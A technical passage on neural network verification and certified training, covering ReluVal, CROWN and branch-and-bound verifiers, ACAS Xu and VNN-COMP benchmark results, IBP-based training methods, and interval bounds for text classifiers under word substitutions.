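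The other six each apply to one network. One requires a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. Another rules out strong turns when vertical separation is large, and its input box covers every angle and all distances up to 60,760 feet.

ReluVal first computes symbolic bounds for the whole box. If they are inconclusive, it tests a sample point for a violation, then cuts the box in two and repeats the process on each half. It splits the input with the largest product of range and estimated effect on the output. Wang and colleagues compared it with Reluplex, an exact solver whose paper introduced the ten properties.

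| Property | Networks | Reluplex, seconds | ReluVal, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, slow intruder: score below 1,500 | 45 | over 443,560, with timeouts | 14,603 |
| Distant, slow intruder: score never the highest | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | over 86,400, timed out | 9,240 |
| Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 220,331 | 47 |

Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal reached a decision, either a proof or a counterexample, an average of 200 times faster than Reluplex. The speedup ranged from almost none to more than 24,000 times, the latter on one of five properties they added. They also found that some of Reluplex's counterexamples were false because of rounding errors. ReluVal avoids this problem by rounding its bounds outward.

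ReluVal can also show where a property fails. In one test, the network was supposed to advise a strong right turn while only the distance varied, from 400 to 10,000 feet. ReluVal proved that it did so up to about 6,402 feet and found violations beyond that.

Splitting with symbolic intervals instead of plain ones reduced the average number of successive cuts by 49% and the running time by 99.99%. The running time can fall much more than the number of successive cuts because each level of cuts can double the number of pieces. Going from 26 levels to 13, for example, reduces the maximum from about 67 million pieces to about 8,000.

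Plain intervals are still not sufficient, even on much faster hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on 186 pairs of an ACAS Xu network and a property. The property holds in 139 of them. Agate, an early-stage tool that runs IBP with input splitting on a graphics processor, proved only 85 of those 139 within a limit of 116 seconds each.

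ReluVal was less effective on image networks, which have many more inputs. On an MNIST network with 784 inputs, it proved 956 of 1,000 test images safe when each pixel could change by up to 1, and 721 when the limit was 2.

### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation, introduced for general activations by CROWN, keeps a formula even when a neuron is unstable. If the neuron's input z runs from l < 0 to u > 0, its ReLU lies between two straight lines:

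α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph on this interval. Other operations have similar bounds. If x is in [p, q] and y is in [s, t], then (x − p)(y − s) is never negative, which gives their product the lower bound xy ≥ s·x + p·y − p·s.

With x2 between 0 and 0.3, the input of h2 runs from −0.1 to 0.4, so h2 is at most 0.8(x1 + x2 − 0.5) + 0.08. Substituting this into y = h1 − h2 gives

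y ≥ 0.2·x1 − 1.8·x2 + 0.32.

The right-hand side has a minimum of −0.14 on the box, at x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.3. This lower bound is tighter than IBP's −0.3, and the true minimum is −0.1. For the upper bound on y, the lower line with α = 1 gives the exact value, 0.5, while α = 0 gives 0.6. The best slope depends on the property, so a later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the final bound.

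CROWN works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a linear formula in the last hidden layer's neurons, replaces each neuron with its linear upper or lower bound depending on the sign of its coefficient, and continues until only the inputs remain (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). This amounts to multiplying the weight matrices together before taking absolute values, so the bound is exact on a network with no unstable ReLUs.

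One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. But setting the lines at an unstable neuron requires an interval for that neuron's input, and the tightest standard way to get one is another backward pass that treats the neuron as an output. A layer with 1,000 unstable neurons therefore requires propagating 1,000 formulas. Loose intervals in early layers also put the lines further apart in later ones, so looseness accumulates.

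### Zonotopes

A zonotope also records which quantities vary together, but it is propagated forward through the network. It represents each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. The example begins with x1 = 0.5 + 0.1·e1 and x2 = 0.15 + 0.15·e2. An affine layer only recombines the coefficients, so it does not loosen the bounds.

For an unstable ReLU, a common rule uses two parallel lines and adds a variable for the gap between them. The lines for h2 both have slope 0.8, and the resulting bounds on y are [−0.14, 0.52]. The upper bound is slightly looser than CROWN's because the lower line has to be parallel to the upper one.

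Zonotopes are particularly useful against wrapping because a rotated zonotope is still a zonotope. For the earlier system that rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step, a zonotope gives the true radius throughout but needs one extra variable per step. In a network, every unstable neuron adds a variable, so wide layers and long runs require a lot of computation unless the program merges some variables, which loosens the bound again.

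### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines splitting with one of the tighter bounding methods. It discards every piece whose bound proves the property, splits the rest, and stops when no pieces are left, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out. α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on CROWN, first runs an attack and then a single bounding pass, and splits only if neither settles the property. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

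The rule for choosing which input to split should match the bounding method. α,β-CROWN often chooses the input with the largest product of range and coefficient in the linear bound, which is x2 in the example with x2 between 0 and 0.3. Splitting x2 at 0.15 makes h2 stable on the upper half and raises the overall lower bound to −0.1, which is exact. The same split does not improve the bound from plain IBP. Only splitting x1 helps there, and x1 has a small coefficient in the linear bound.

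A verifier can also split on the sign of an unstable neuron's input. If the input of h2 is positive or zero, y = 0.5 − 2·x2, which lies between −0.1 and 0.5. If it is negative or zero, y = x1 − x2, whose largest value on the box is 0.6. But y reaches 0.6 only at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0, which is outside this case because the input of h2 is positive there.

To exclude such points, α,β-CROWN adds a multiple β of a quantity that cannot be negative in the case at hand. Here that quantity is 0.5 − x1 − x2. With β = 1,

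y ≤ (x1 − x2) + (0.5 − x1 − x2) = 0.5 − 2·x2 ≤ 0.5.

Both bounds are now exact.

| Method, with x2 from 0 to 0.3 | Bounds on y |
|---|---|
| IBP | [−0.3, 0.6] |
| Symbolic intervals | [−0.3, 0.6] |
| Zonotope | [−0.14, 0.52] |
| Linear bound propagation | [−0.14, 0.5] |
| Linear bound propagation, split on h2 | [−0.1, 0.5] |
| True range | [−0.1, 0.5] |

Splitting k unstable neurons can produce up to 2^k cases, although many are eliminated early. Splitting inputs usually suits networks with few inputs, while splitting neurons suits networks with many inputs and comparatively few unstable neurons. PyRAT, a verifier based on zonotopes, roughly follows this division.

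A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, but a sigmoid, a sine or a product stays curved however often a verifier splits it. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends α,β-CROWN to these operations with a method called GenBaB. For each operation, GenBaB precomputes a table of the split points that leave the smallest area between the bounding lines. During verification, it estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the final bound.

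The test images for GenBaB were ones that plain CROWN could not verify and for which an attack had found no counterexample. On a small network with sine activations, α,β-CROWN proved 4 of 100 images safe without splitting and 60 with GenBaB. A version that chose neurons by a simpler rule and split at the midpoint proved only 9. GenBaB raised the count from 1 to 49 of 67 images for a one-layer vision transformer, but only from 16 to 20 of 100 for a recurrent network.

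Splitting did not help every network. On a nine-layer sigmoid network for MNIST, the number of verified images stayed at 62 out of 100. Shi and colleagues attribute this to initial bounds that were too loose, possibly because the network had not been trained for robustness.

### What intervals still do in these verifiers

The stronger methods still need intervals, since the lines that bound an unstable ReLU depend on l and u. Any sound interval gives a sound result, so a program can compute all of them in one fast IBP pass and then tighten only those that matter. However, looser intervals can loosen the final bounds. If the interval for the input of h2 were [−0.2, 0.5] instead of [−0.1, 0.4], the lower bound on y would fall from −0.14 to about −0.19.

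An interval is a pair of linear bounds with slope zero, so a program can use the interval of an operation's outputs when it has no better linear relaxation. This loses information about how the operation's output depends on its inputs, but it lets the rest of the calculation continue. ReluVal does something similar at unstable neurons.

Interval bounds are occasionally tighter. With α = 1, the lower line for h2 falls to −0.1, while IBP's lower bound is at least 0 because a ReLU's output is never negative. A program can compute both bounds and keep the tighter one.

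### Where the benchmarks stand

ACAS Xu is no longer a hard benchmark. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each decided all 186 cases within the 116-second limit per case. ReluVal had needed an average of almost an hour per network to check the property that the score is never the highest. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second overall.

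The competition also shows how much splitting matters when there are few inputs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes tight bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN but doesn't split the input box, proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. Agate proved 85 by computing cruder bounds on many small boxes.

The order was reversed across the main track, where Agate proved 254 properties, SuperSimple 544 and α,β-CROWN 1,982. The comparison is rough because Agate was unfinished and did not enter every benchmark. Agate and SuperSimple did not always succeed on problems with few inputs either. On a set of safety certificates for control systems with two to six state variables, they proved none of the six true properties, while three stronger tools proved all six.

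Larger image classifiers remain difficult even for the best tools. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark drawn from six convolutional networks trained to be easier to certify. In a run by the benchmark's author, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. On one of the networks, it timed out on 14% of the properties. The competition used 60 of the 60,000 properties, chosen to include many hard ones, and the best tool decided 38.

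## Training a network so that interval bounds suffice

The looseness of interval bounds depends on the network's weights, which a verifier cannot change. Certified training adjusts those weights by computing IBP bounds for every training example and including them in the loss, so the network learns to be both accurate and easy to certify. On a network trained this way, plain IBP can give results close to those of an exact solver.

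### The loss for a classifier

Ordinary training of a classifier minimises the cross-entropy. For scores z and correct class t, it is

ℓ(z, t) = ln(1 + Σ exp(z_i − z_t)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes i. The loss approaches zero as the correct score pulls ahead of the others. Gowal and colleagues add a second term, and each training step then works as follows:

1. Put a box of radius ε around the input x and run IBP to bound every score.
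2. Build worst-case scores ẑ from the lower bound of the correct class and the upper bounds of all the others.
3. Compute L = κ·ℓ(z, t) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(ẑ, t), where κ is a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the weights and update them.

Suppose the correct class scores 2.0 and the only other class scores 0.5, which gives an ordinary loss of 0.20. If IBP bounds the two scores within [0.8, 3.2] and [−0.4, 1.4], the worst-case scores are 0.8 and 1.4, and their loss is 1.04. With κ = 1/2, L is 0.62. IBP certifies the example once the correct class has the higher worst-case score.

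Step 4 needs no special technique because the bounds are computed with matrix products, absolute values and ReLUs, which standard software can differentiate. For a small network on MNIST, Gowal and colleagues report that one pass through the training data takes 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with training on PGD attacks, and two minutes with an earlier certified training method based on linear programming.

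The bounds of an untrained network are so wide that starting at the full radius makes training unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with κ = 1 and the radius ε = 0, then slowly lower κ to 1/2 and raise ε to its target. They found the gradual increase in ε necessary. The target can be larger than the radius to be certified. For example, their best MNIST network for a radius of 0.1 was trained with a target of 0.2.

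### The loss for a controller

A controller has no correct class, but its properties have the same form, a·y + d ≤ 0. If its output y must stay between y_min and y_max, the two properties are y − y_max ≤ 0 and y_min − y ≤ 0. With IBP bounds l and u on y, a suitable loss is

L = κ·(y − y*)² + (1 − κ)·[max(0, u − y_max) + max(0, y_min − l)],

where y* is the action that the controller should imitate. A reinforcement learning objective could replace the squared error. The bracket is zero exactly when IBP proves both properties on the box. If they must hold over a whole region of states, the boxes have to cover that region, and the certificate comes from a last run of IBP after the weights have stopped changing.

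The two-neuron network from earlier shows what this loss does. Suppose y = h1 − h2 must stay between −0.2 and 0.6. The network satisfies this property, but IBP's bounds are [−0.3, 0.5], so the penalty in the bracket is 0.1. If training can adjust the weight v in y = h1 − v·h2, IBP's lower bound is 0.1 − 0.4v. Lowering v from 1 to 0.75 raises this bound to −0.2, which removes the penalty, and increases the tightness ratio from 0.5 to 0.57.

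The change also alters the function from 0.5 − 2·x2 to 0.375 + 0.25·x1 − 1.75·x2, which depends on x1. A different network, ReLU(1 − 2·x2) − 0.5, computes the original function on this box, and IBP is exact on it. Training all the weights may produce such a network, or it may produce one with a worse fit.

### Why the bounds become tight

Paths that cancel in the real network widen IBP's bounds without affecting the output, so removing them lowers IBP's worst-case loss without worsening the fit. Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for linear networks, showing that under some conditions on the gradients, a small step that reduces the extra loss due to the perturbation never lowers the tightness. In their experiments on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, tightness rose with the training radius and reached 0.98, while training on PGD attacks barely changed it.

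The effect is visible in the verified error, which Gowal and colleagues computed for IBP-trained networks both with IBP alone and with a time-limited exact solver.

| Dataset and radius | Verified error, IBP alone | Verified error, exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

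On three of these four networks, the solver adds less than one percentage point.

ReLUs that output zero on the whole box also help, because they contribute no width. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, counted the states of the ReLUs in seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 2/255. In the IBP-trained network, 73% were always off, 26% were always on and only 1% were unstable. In a network trained on PGD attacks, 66% were unstable under IBP bounds.

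### What the network gives up

The loss on the worst-case scores depends roughly on the margin at the centre of the box plus the radius of the bounds. Müller and colleagues point out that these two conflict, because a network that responds strongly to features that separate the classes also responds to changes in them. Tight bounds also restrict the signs of the weights, as described earlier. A neuron that is always off adds nothing to the network's capacity.

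The result is underfitting. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell. If overfitting were the problem, accuracy on the training images would have stayed high.

Clean accuracy falls the most under IBP training. In Mao and colleagues' comparison of four-layer networks on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy at a radius of 2/255 was 81.2% with training on PGD attacks and 63.0% with IBP training. At 8/255, the figures were 69.3% and 42.2%. Gowal and colleagues tested ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A network with ordinary training classified about 51% of them correctly. An IBP-trained network classified 16% correctly, and 6% of all images were both correctly classified and certified.

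This sacrifice can be too large even when certified accuracy is the only goal. On a small network, Mao and colleagues found that the strong regularisation of IBP training lowered certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 and raised it at radii of 0.01 and above. A method that regularises less strongly is therefore better suited to small perturbations.

### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that training with tighter bounds usually produces worse networks, even though tighter bounds ought to restrict the network less than IBP's loose ones do. They trained the same convolutional network on MNIST with five bounding methods at a radius of 0.3, and certified each network with the method used to train it.

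| Bounds used in training | Loss is continuous | Loss has low sensitivity | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| Symbolic intervals | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN, with IBP for the inner layers | no | no | 75.4% |
| CROWN | no | no | 70.2% |
| Zonotopes | yes | no | 69.8% |

All four alternatives certify more than IBP on an ordinarily trained network. But across four image datasets and several architectures, IBP training gave the best results in all but one case. The exception was a fully connected network on pictures of clothing, where the CROWN variant with IBP for the inner layers reached 41.1% and IBP reached 40.4%.

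The cause must lie in the search for good weights. If one method's bounds are always at least as tight as another's, the best weights for the looser method would certify at least as many inputs under the tighter one, so a perfect optimiser could never do worse with tighter bounds. Gradient descent is not perfect, and Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties that make it harder for gradient descent to find good weights.

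CROWN's bounds can be discontinuous in the network's weights. For example, suppose a network takes an input x between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is a trainable weight near 0. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below by 0 if more of its input interval lies below zero, and by the ReLU's input if more lies above. When w is just below 0, CROWN uses the constant 0, and the output's lower bound is 1. When w is just above 0, it uses the line x + w, and the bound drops to w, which is almost 0. The gradient on one side of this jump contains no information about the bound on the other side. IBP's lower bound is 1 on both sides.

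The other property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, IBP's output bounds are piecewise linear. Zonotopes and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l) at unstable neurons, where u and l depend on the weights. Each later layer adds up many such ratios, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials of very high degree. For three affine layers of width 100 with two ReLU layers between them, Jovanović and colleagues' formula allows a degree of up to 60,000. Such functions can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

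The strongest support for the role of continuity comes from an experiment that deliberately loosened IBP's bounds. One version widened every interval before a ReLU by a fixed amount. Another widened them by an amount that never exceeded the fixed one but jumped frequently as the weights changed. At one setting, the fixed version reached a certified accuracy of 73.4%, while the jumping version reached 24.9% despite having tighter bounds.

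This does not show how much each property contributes in a real network. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to improve the tighter methods, but fixing one property tended to worsen another, and no modified version beat IBP. A later paper, *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), builds on the explanation by smoothing the loss so that training can use tighter bounds.

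### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

Other methods keep IBP but reduce its influence. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, runs a PGD attack to find a point in the box where the loss is high. It then draws a much smaller box of radius λε around that point, shifting the small box if needed to keep it inside the original. IBP computes bounds over only the small box. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary IBP training, and λ = 0 gives training on attacks alone.

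Training on a small box inside the perturbation set leaves out most of that set, so the training loss is no longer a sound bound on the worst case. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the full set after training. A smaller box helps because IBP's looseness shrinks faster than the box does. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 2/255, Müller and colleagues report 79.2% clean accuracy and 62.8% certified accuracy, compared with 66.8% and 52.9% for the best earlier IBP result. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by only 3.4 points and certified accuracy by only 0.2.

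However, plain IBP is no longer enough to certify a network trained with a lower λ. Müller and colleagues verified networks trained with many values of λ using three methods. At λ = 1, IBP certified almost as many images as the strongest method, which used branch and bound. As λ fell, IBP certified far fewer images, while branch and bound certified more at first and fewer only when λ became very small. A team that has to verify with IBP alone, for example because a check must run in milliseconds, therefore needs a λ close to 1, which lowers clean accuracy.

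De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, get similar results from a simpler formula. Their MTL-IBP loss is

L = (1 − α)·ℓ(attack) + α·ℓ(ẑ),

where ℓ(attack) is the loss at a point found by an attack and ẑ are IBP's worst-case scores on the full box. A variant called CC-IBP mixes the scores before computing the loss. In all these methods a single number, α or λ, moves the loss continuously from the attack's underestimate of the worst case to IBP's overestimate. De Palma and colleagues argue that this adjustability matters more than the exact formula. They also found that the setting closest to the true worst-case loss was not always the one that gave the best network.

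### How to compare the methods

Every method here has a setting that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and papers have usually reported one setting per method. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that this makes comparisons between methods unreliable. They instead compare Pareto fronts. A method's Pareto front is the set of its results that no other result beats on one kind of accuracy without being worse on the other. They searched for the fronts automatically, using 300 training runs for each method on each benchmark.

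Nearly all the published results were under-tuned. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR gained more than one point in both clean and certified accuracy over the best earlier results. The older CROWN-IBP, which moves from CROWN bounds to IBP bounds during training, gained almost six points in clean accuracy. SABR was best when clean accuracy was the priority, and MTL-IBP gave slightly stronger certificates. At 8/255 the methods performed about equally well, and plain IBP and CROWN-IBP were among the best for high clean accuracy.

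Kaulen and colleagues also criticise the common practice of choosing settings on the test set. When they chose settings on separate validation images instead, every CIFAR-10 front at 2/255 was worse. This held out a fifth of the training set, so having less training data may explain part of the drop, but published accuracies are probably still somewhat too high.

Verification needs less time than it is usually given. Cutting the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the fronts unchanged and reduced total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208.

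### Learning from a robust teacher

A network trained on attacks is more accurate than a certifiable one but almost impossible to certify. Two papers from 2026 use such a network as a teacher, a method known as distillation. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) describes CC-Dist, which adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that pulls the student's last hidden layer towards the teacher's. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, average clean accuracy over six runs rose from 79.8% to 81.6%, and average certified accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point, and the change in certified accuracy was within the noise. The teacher does not need to be certifiable. In one run at 2/255, the verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 test images for the teacher and 64.4% for the student.

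Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduce AD-CERT, which matches outputs instead of hidden layers. It trains the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one, and adds the IBP loss on the full box. They compare AD-CERT with published results for the other methods.

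| Method | Clean / certified accuracy at 2/255 | Clean / certified accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% |

The differences between the newer methods are small compared with the effect of tuning. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist in their own set-up at 2/255, with settings chosen for AD-CERT, its certified accuracy was 59.8%, almost five points below the published figure. They acknowledge that more tuning could narrow this gap. Only a comparison of full Pareto fronts could show which kind of distillation is better.

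Progress has almost stopped at the larger radius. The IBP-trained network of Gowal and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 32% in 2018, and AD-CERT reaches 36%. The clean accuracy of AD-CERT's student is also almost 20 points below its teacher's. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this radius, since SortNet, a specialised architecture, reaches 40%.

### Evidence outside image classification

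All the accuracies above come from image classifiers. Researchers have also trained text classifiers on plain IBP bounds and used feedback from a verifier to train a controller for network congestion, so the basic approach is not limited to images. The experiments with SABR, MTL-IBP and distillation described here do not show how much these refinements would help on text or control. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which SABR's small box improved both the ordinary and certified performance of a network that compresses and reconstructs images.

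In language processing, training on the box around a word's synonyms protects the network against many inputs that no sentence can produce, which may lower clean accuracy. Controllers often have only a few inputs, so splitting the input region after training takes little compute. A small weight on the IBP loss may then be enough, because the verifier can remove much of the remaining looseness in the bounds.

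### Practical choices

Plain IBP training is a sensible first attempt because it is fast and the resulting network is easy to verify. If clean accuracy is too low and a stronger verifier is available, SABR or MTL-IBP is the next method to try.

Shi and colleagues draw the initial weights of a layer with n inputs from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. This keeps the average interval width constant across layers at the start of training, which keeps the loss manageable but does not improve the tightness ratio.

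**Normalisation.** IBP training tends to switch too many ReLUs off. Shi and colleagues counter this with batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each neuron's values using averages over a batch of examples. They apply it after every affine layer and, during the warm-up, add penalties that keep the interval widths stable and the ReLU states balanced. With these changes they trained a CIFAR-10 network in 160 passes through the data, compared with 2,000 for an earlier method, and reached a verified error of 65.03% at a perturbation radius of 8/255.

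Later work often dropped the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss. Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP and CROWN-IBP do better when training keeps this shift and spends more time on the ordinary loss. The most influential settings include λ for SABR and α for MTL-IBP, and, for both methods, the strength of the attack and the training radius. The best training radius is often larger than the radius to be certified.

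Widening a network usually helps a little, but adding layers beyond about seven does not. When Mao and colleagues doubled the width of a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 55.9% to 56.2% with IBP and from 62.8% to 63.3% with SABR. At 8/255, doubling the width lowered IBP's certified accuracy by 0.2 points.

### Signs of failure

Training can fail deceptively by producing a network that gives the same output for every input. Its bounds have zero width, so IBP is exact and every label is provably stable. When Jovanović and colleagues loosened the intervals, several settings gave a certified accuracy of 11.3% in all four runs. About 11.3% of MNIST's test images show a one, so these networks probably classified every image as a one.

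For a classifier with K equally common classes, a loss stuck near ln K (0.69 for two classes, 2.30 for ten) suggests that the network gives nearly the same output for every input. Clean and certified accuracy will also be almost equal, and close to the share of the most common class. A controller can fail in the same way and still be certified, because a constant output within the permitted range satisfies the property. Detecting this failure requires checking the squared error or testing how well the controller does its job.

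If the worst-case loss is enormous from the first step, the bounds have usually exploded, and training needs a better initialisation or a slower increase in ε. If the loss jumps when ε grows, ε is increasing too fast. If most ReLUs are off and accuracy is low even on the training data, the IBP loss has too much weight or the network is too narrow. If accuracy under attack is high but certified accuracy is low, the verifier may be too weak for the network, and either a tighter verifier or a larger α or λ can close the gap.

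## Certifying text classifiers against changed words and characters

An image's perturbation set is usually already a box, because each pixel can vary a little independently of the others. People alter a text by replacing, deleting or inserting whole words or characters, which produces a large but finite number of texts. IBP needs a box that contains all of them. Two research groups worked out how to build one in 2019, and their experiments show that how tightly this first box fits the texts strongly affects how much IBP can prove.

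### From a list of synonyms to a box

A text classifier begins by replacing each word with a list of numbers, its embedding vector. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give every word in a text a list of allowed substitutes and draw the smallest box that contains their vectors. For the word at position i, coordinate j of the box runs from

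min φ(w)_j to max φ(w)_j,

where w ranges over the original word and its substitutes, and φ(w) is the vector of w. Each position has its own box, so the input set covers every combination of substitutions, including texts in which every word has changed.

Suppose a word has one synonym, their vectors are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a neuron computes the first coordinate minus the second. The neuron's value is 0 for both words. The smallest box around the two vectors is the unit square, which also contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), so IBP gives the interval [−1, 1]. Computing the neuron's value for each word and then taking the smallest and largest results gives the exact interval, [0, 0].

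Drawing the box one layer later therefore avoids the looseness that the first box would have caused in that layer. This works as long as the network processes each word separately. Once a neuron combines several words, the program would have to evaluate that neuron for every combination of substitutes.

Jia and colleagues apply a learned affine map and then a ReLU to each word's standard 300-number vector, and draw the boxes around the transformed vectors. Training on IBP bounds adjusts the map so that each box fits its group of substitutes more closely. After IBP training, the transformation shrank the box, relative to the spread of the whole vocabulary, for 78.2% of words with substitutes, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training.

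When Jia and colleagues left out the transformation, or kept it but drew the boxes before it, they could not train a convolutional network to a certified accuracy above 52.2% on film reviews labelled positive or negative. A classifier that gives every review the same label would reach about 50%.

Giving all the substitutes for a word the same vector would shrink each box to a point, but because substitution lists overlap, whole chains of near-synonyms would have to share that vector. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would end up in a single group, which includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

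### When every word may change

Jia and colleagues tested their method on IMDB, a set of film reviews. They allowed up to eight substitutes per word, taken from its nearest neighbours in a vector space that keeps antonyms apart. At test time, a language model also removed substitutes that made the text much less probable. The certificate does not establish whether the remaining substitutes keep the meaning. The median review has 10^31 variants, and the review with the most has 10^271.

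Their second dataset was SNLI, which consists of pairs of sentences. The classifier must decide whether the first sentence, the premise, implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Only the second sentence, the hypothesis, could change.

An attack provided an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. It kept a population of 60 altered texts and changed and recombined them for 40 rounds. The table gives accuracy under this attack, then certified accuracy.

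| Network | Ordinary training | IBP training |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, average of word vectors | 9.6% / 0.8% | 70.5% / 68.9% |
| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9% / 0.1% | 75.0% / 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM (a recurrent network) | 6.9% / 0.0% | 64.7% / 63.0% |
| SNLI, sum of word vectors | 40.5% / 2.3% | 75.0% / 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3% / 1.4% | 73.7% / 72.4% |

For the IBP-trained convolutional network, the true robust accuracy on these reviews lies between 74.2% and 75.0%, so looseness lowers the certified accuracy by at most 0.8 points. The ordinary network has a certified accuracy of almost zero, mostly because it is not robust, as its accuracy under attack of only 7.9% shows. On SNLI, the limits for ordinary training are nearly 40 points apart, so we can conclude little from them about how robust those networks are.

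The LSTM had the lowest certified accuracy of the three IMDB networks. Jia and colleagues suggest that the bounds grow looser along its long chain of computations. However, its accuracy under attack was only 1.7 points higher than its certified accuracy, so most of its disadvantage after IBP training is a real loss of accuracy, possibly because loose bounds made training harder.

Adding random variants to the training data did much less. With four variants per review, the convolutional network reached 35.2% accuracy under attack and 0.3% certified accuracy. Four variants cover almost none of the 10^31 possible texts.

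IBP training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB, and from 83% to 79% for the simpler SNLI network. As with images, the networks underfitted. The convolutional network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help.

Jia and colleagues enlarged the boxes gradually during training, just as image methods increase the radius. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy from 72.5% to 67.6% for the convolutional network and from 68.8% to 46.6% for the network that averages word vectors. Training took two to four times as long as ordinary training. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours on the same reviews.

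Jia and colleagues deleted all words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary from the reviews. Those words had no substitutes, so a network could otherwise have become certifiable in an unhelpful way, by basing its predictions on them alone.

### When only a few characters may change

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) allows at most d substitutions per text, because a typist may make two or three errors in a sentence but not one in every word.

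A box around the embedding vectors cannot express a limit on the number of substitutions. Each coordinate belongs to one position in the text, and a single substitution can move it to its lowest or highest value. The smallest box around all texts with one substitution is therefore the same as the smallest box around all texts with any number of substitutions.

Huang and colleagues use a simplex instead, a shape whose points are all the weighted averages of a set of corners. Let x be the original text as a list of numbers, and let p_1, …, p_M be all the texts with exactly one substitution. The corners are x itself and the points

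x + d·(p_m − x), for m = 1, …, M.

This set is large enough to contain the vector of any text with at most d substitutions at different positions. If the text has j substitutions, its vector is x plus j differences of the form p_m − x. This vector is the average of the j matching corners and d − j copies of x, so it lies in the simplex.

The program passes every corner through the first layer and takes the smallest and largest value of each neuron. If the layer is an affine map followed by an activation that never decreases, these bounds are exact for the simplex, because an affine function reaches its extremes at corners. Ordinary IBP computes the bounds from the second layer on. The number of corners depends on M but not on d, so allowing more substitutions does not increase the amount of computation.

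The simplex is still larger than the real perturbation set. Suppose a text has 20 words, each with one substitute. Substituting one particular word raises a first-layer neuron by 1.0, and substituting any of the other 19 raises it by 0.2. With up to three substitutions, the neuron can rise by at most 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. The simplex allows a rise of 3 × 1.0 = 3.0, because one of its corners moves the most influential word three times as far as the real substitution does. A separate box for each word allows 1.0 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8.

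The simplex bound can also be looser than the box bound. A convolutional neuron takes input from only a few neighbouring positions. If substitutions at three of these positions raise its value by 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2, the boxes give the exact limit of 1.4, while the simplex again gives 3.0. A program can therefore keep the tighter bound for each neuron.

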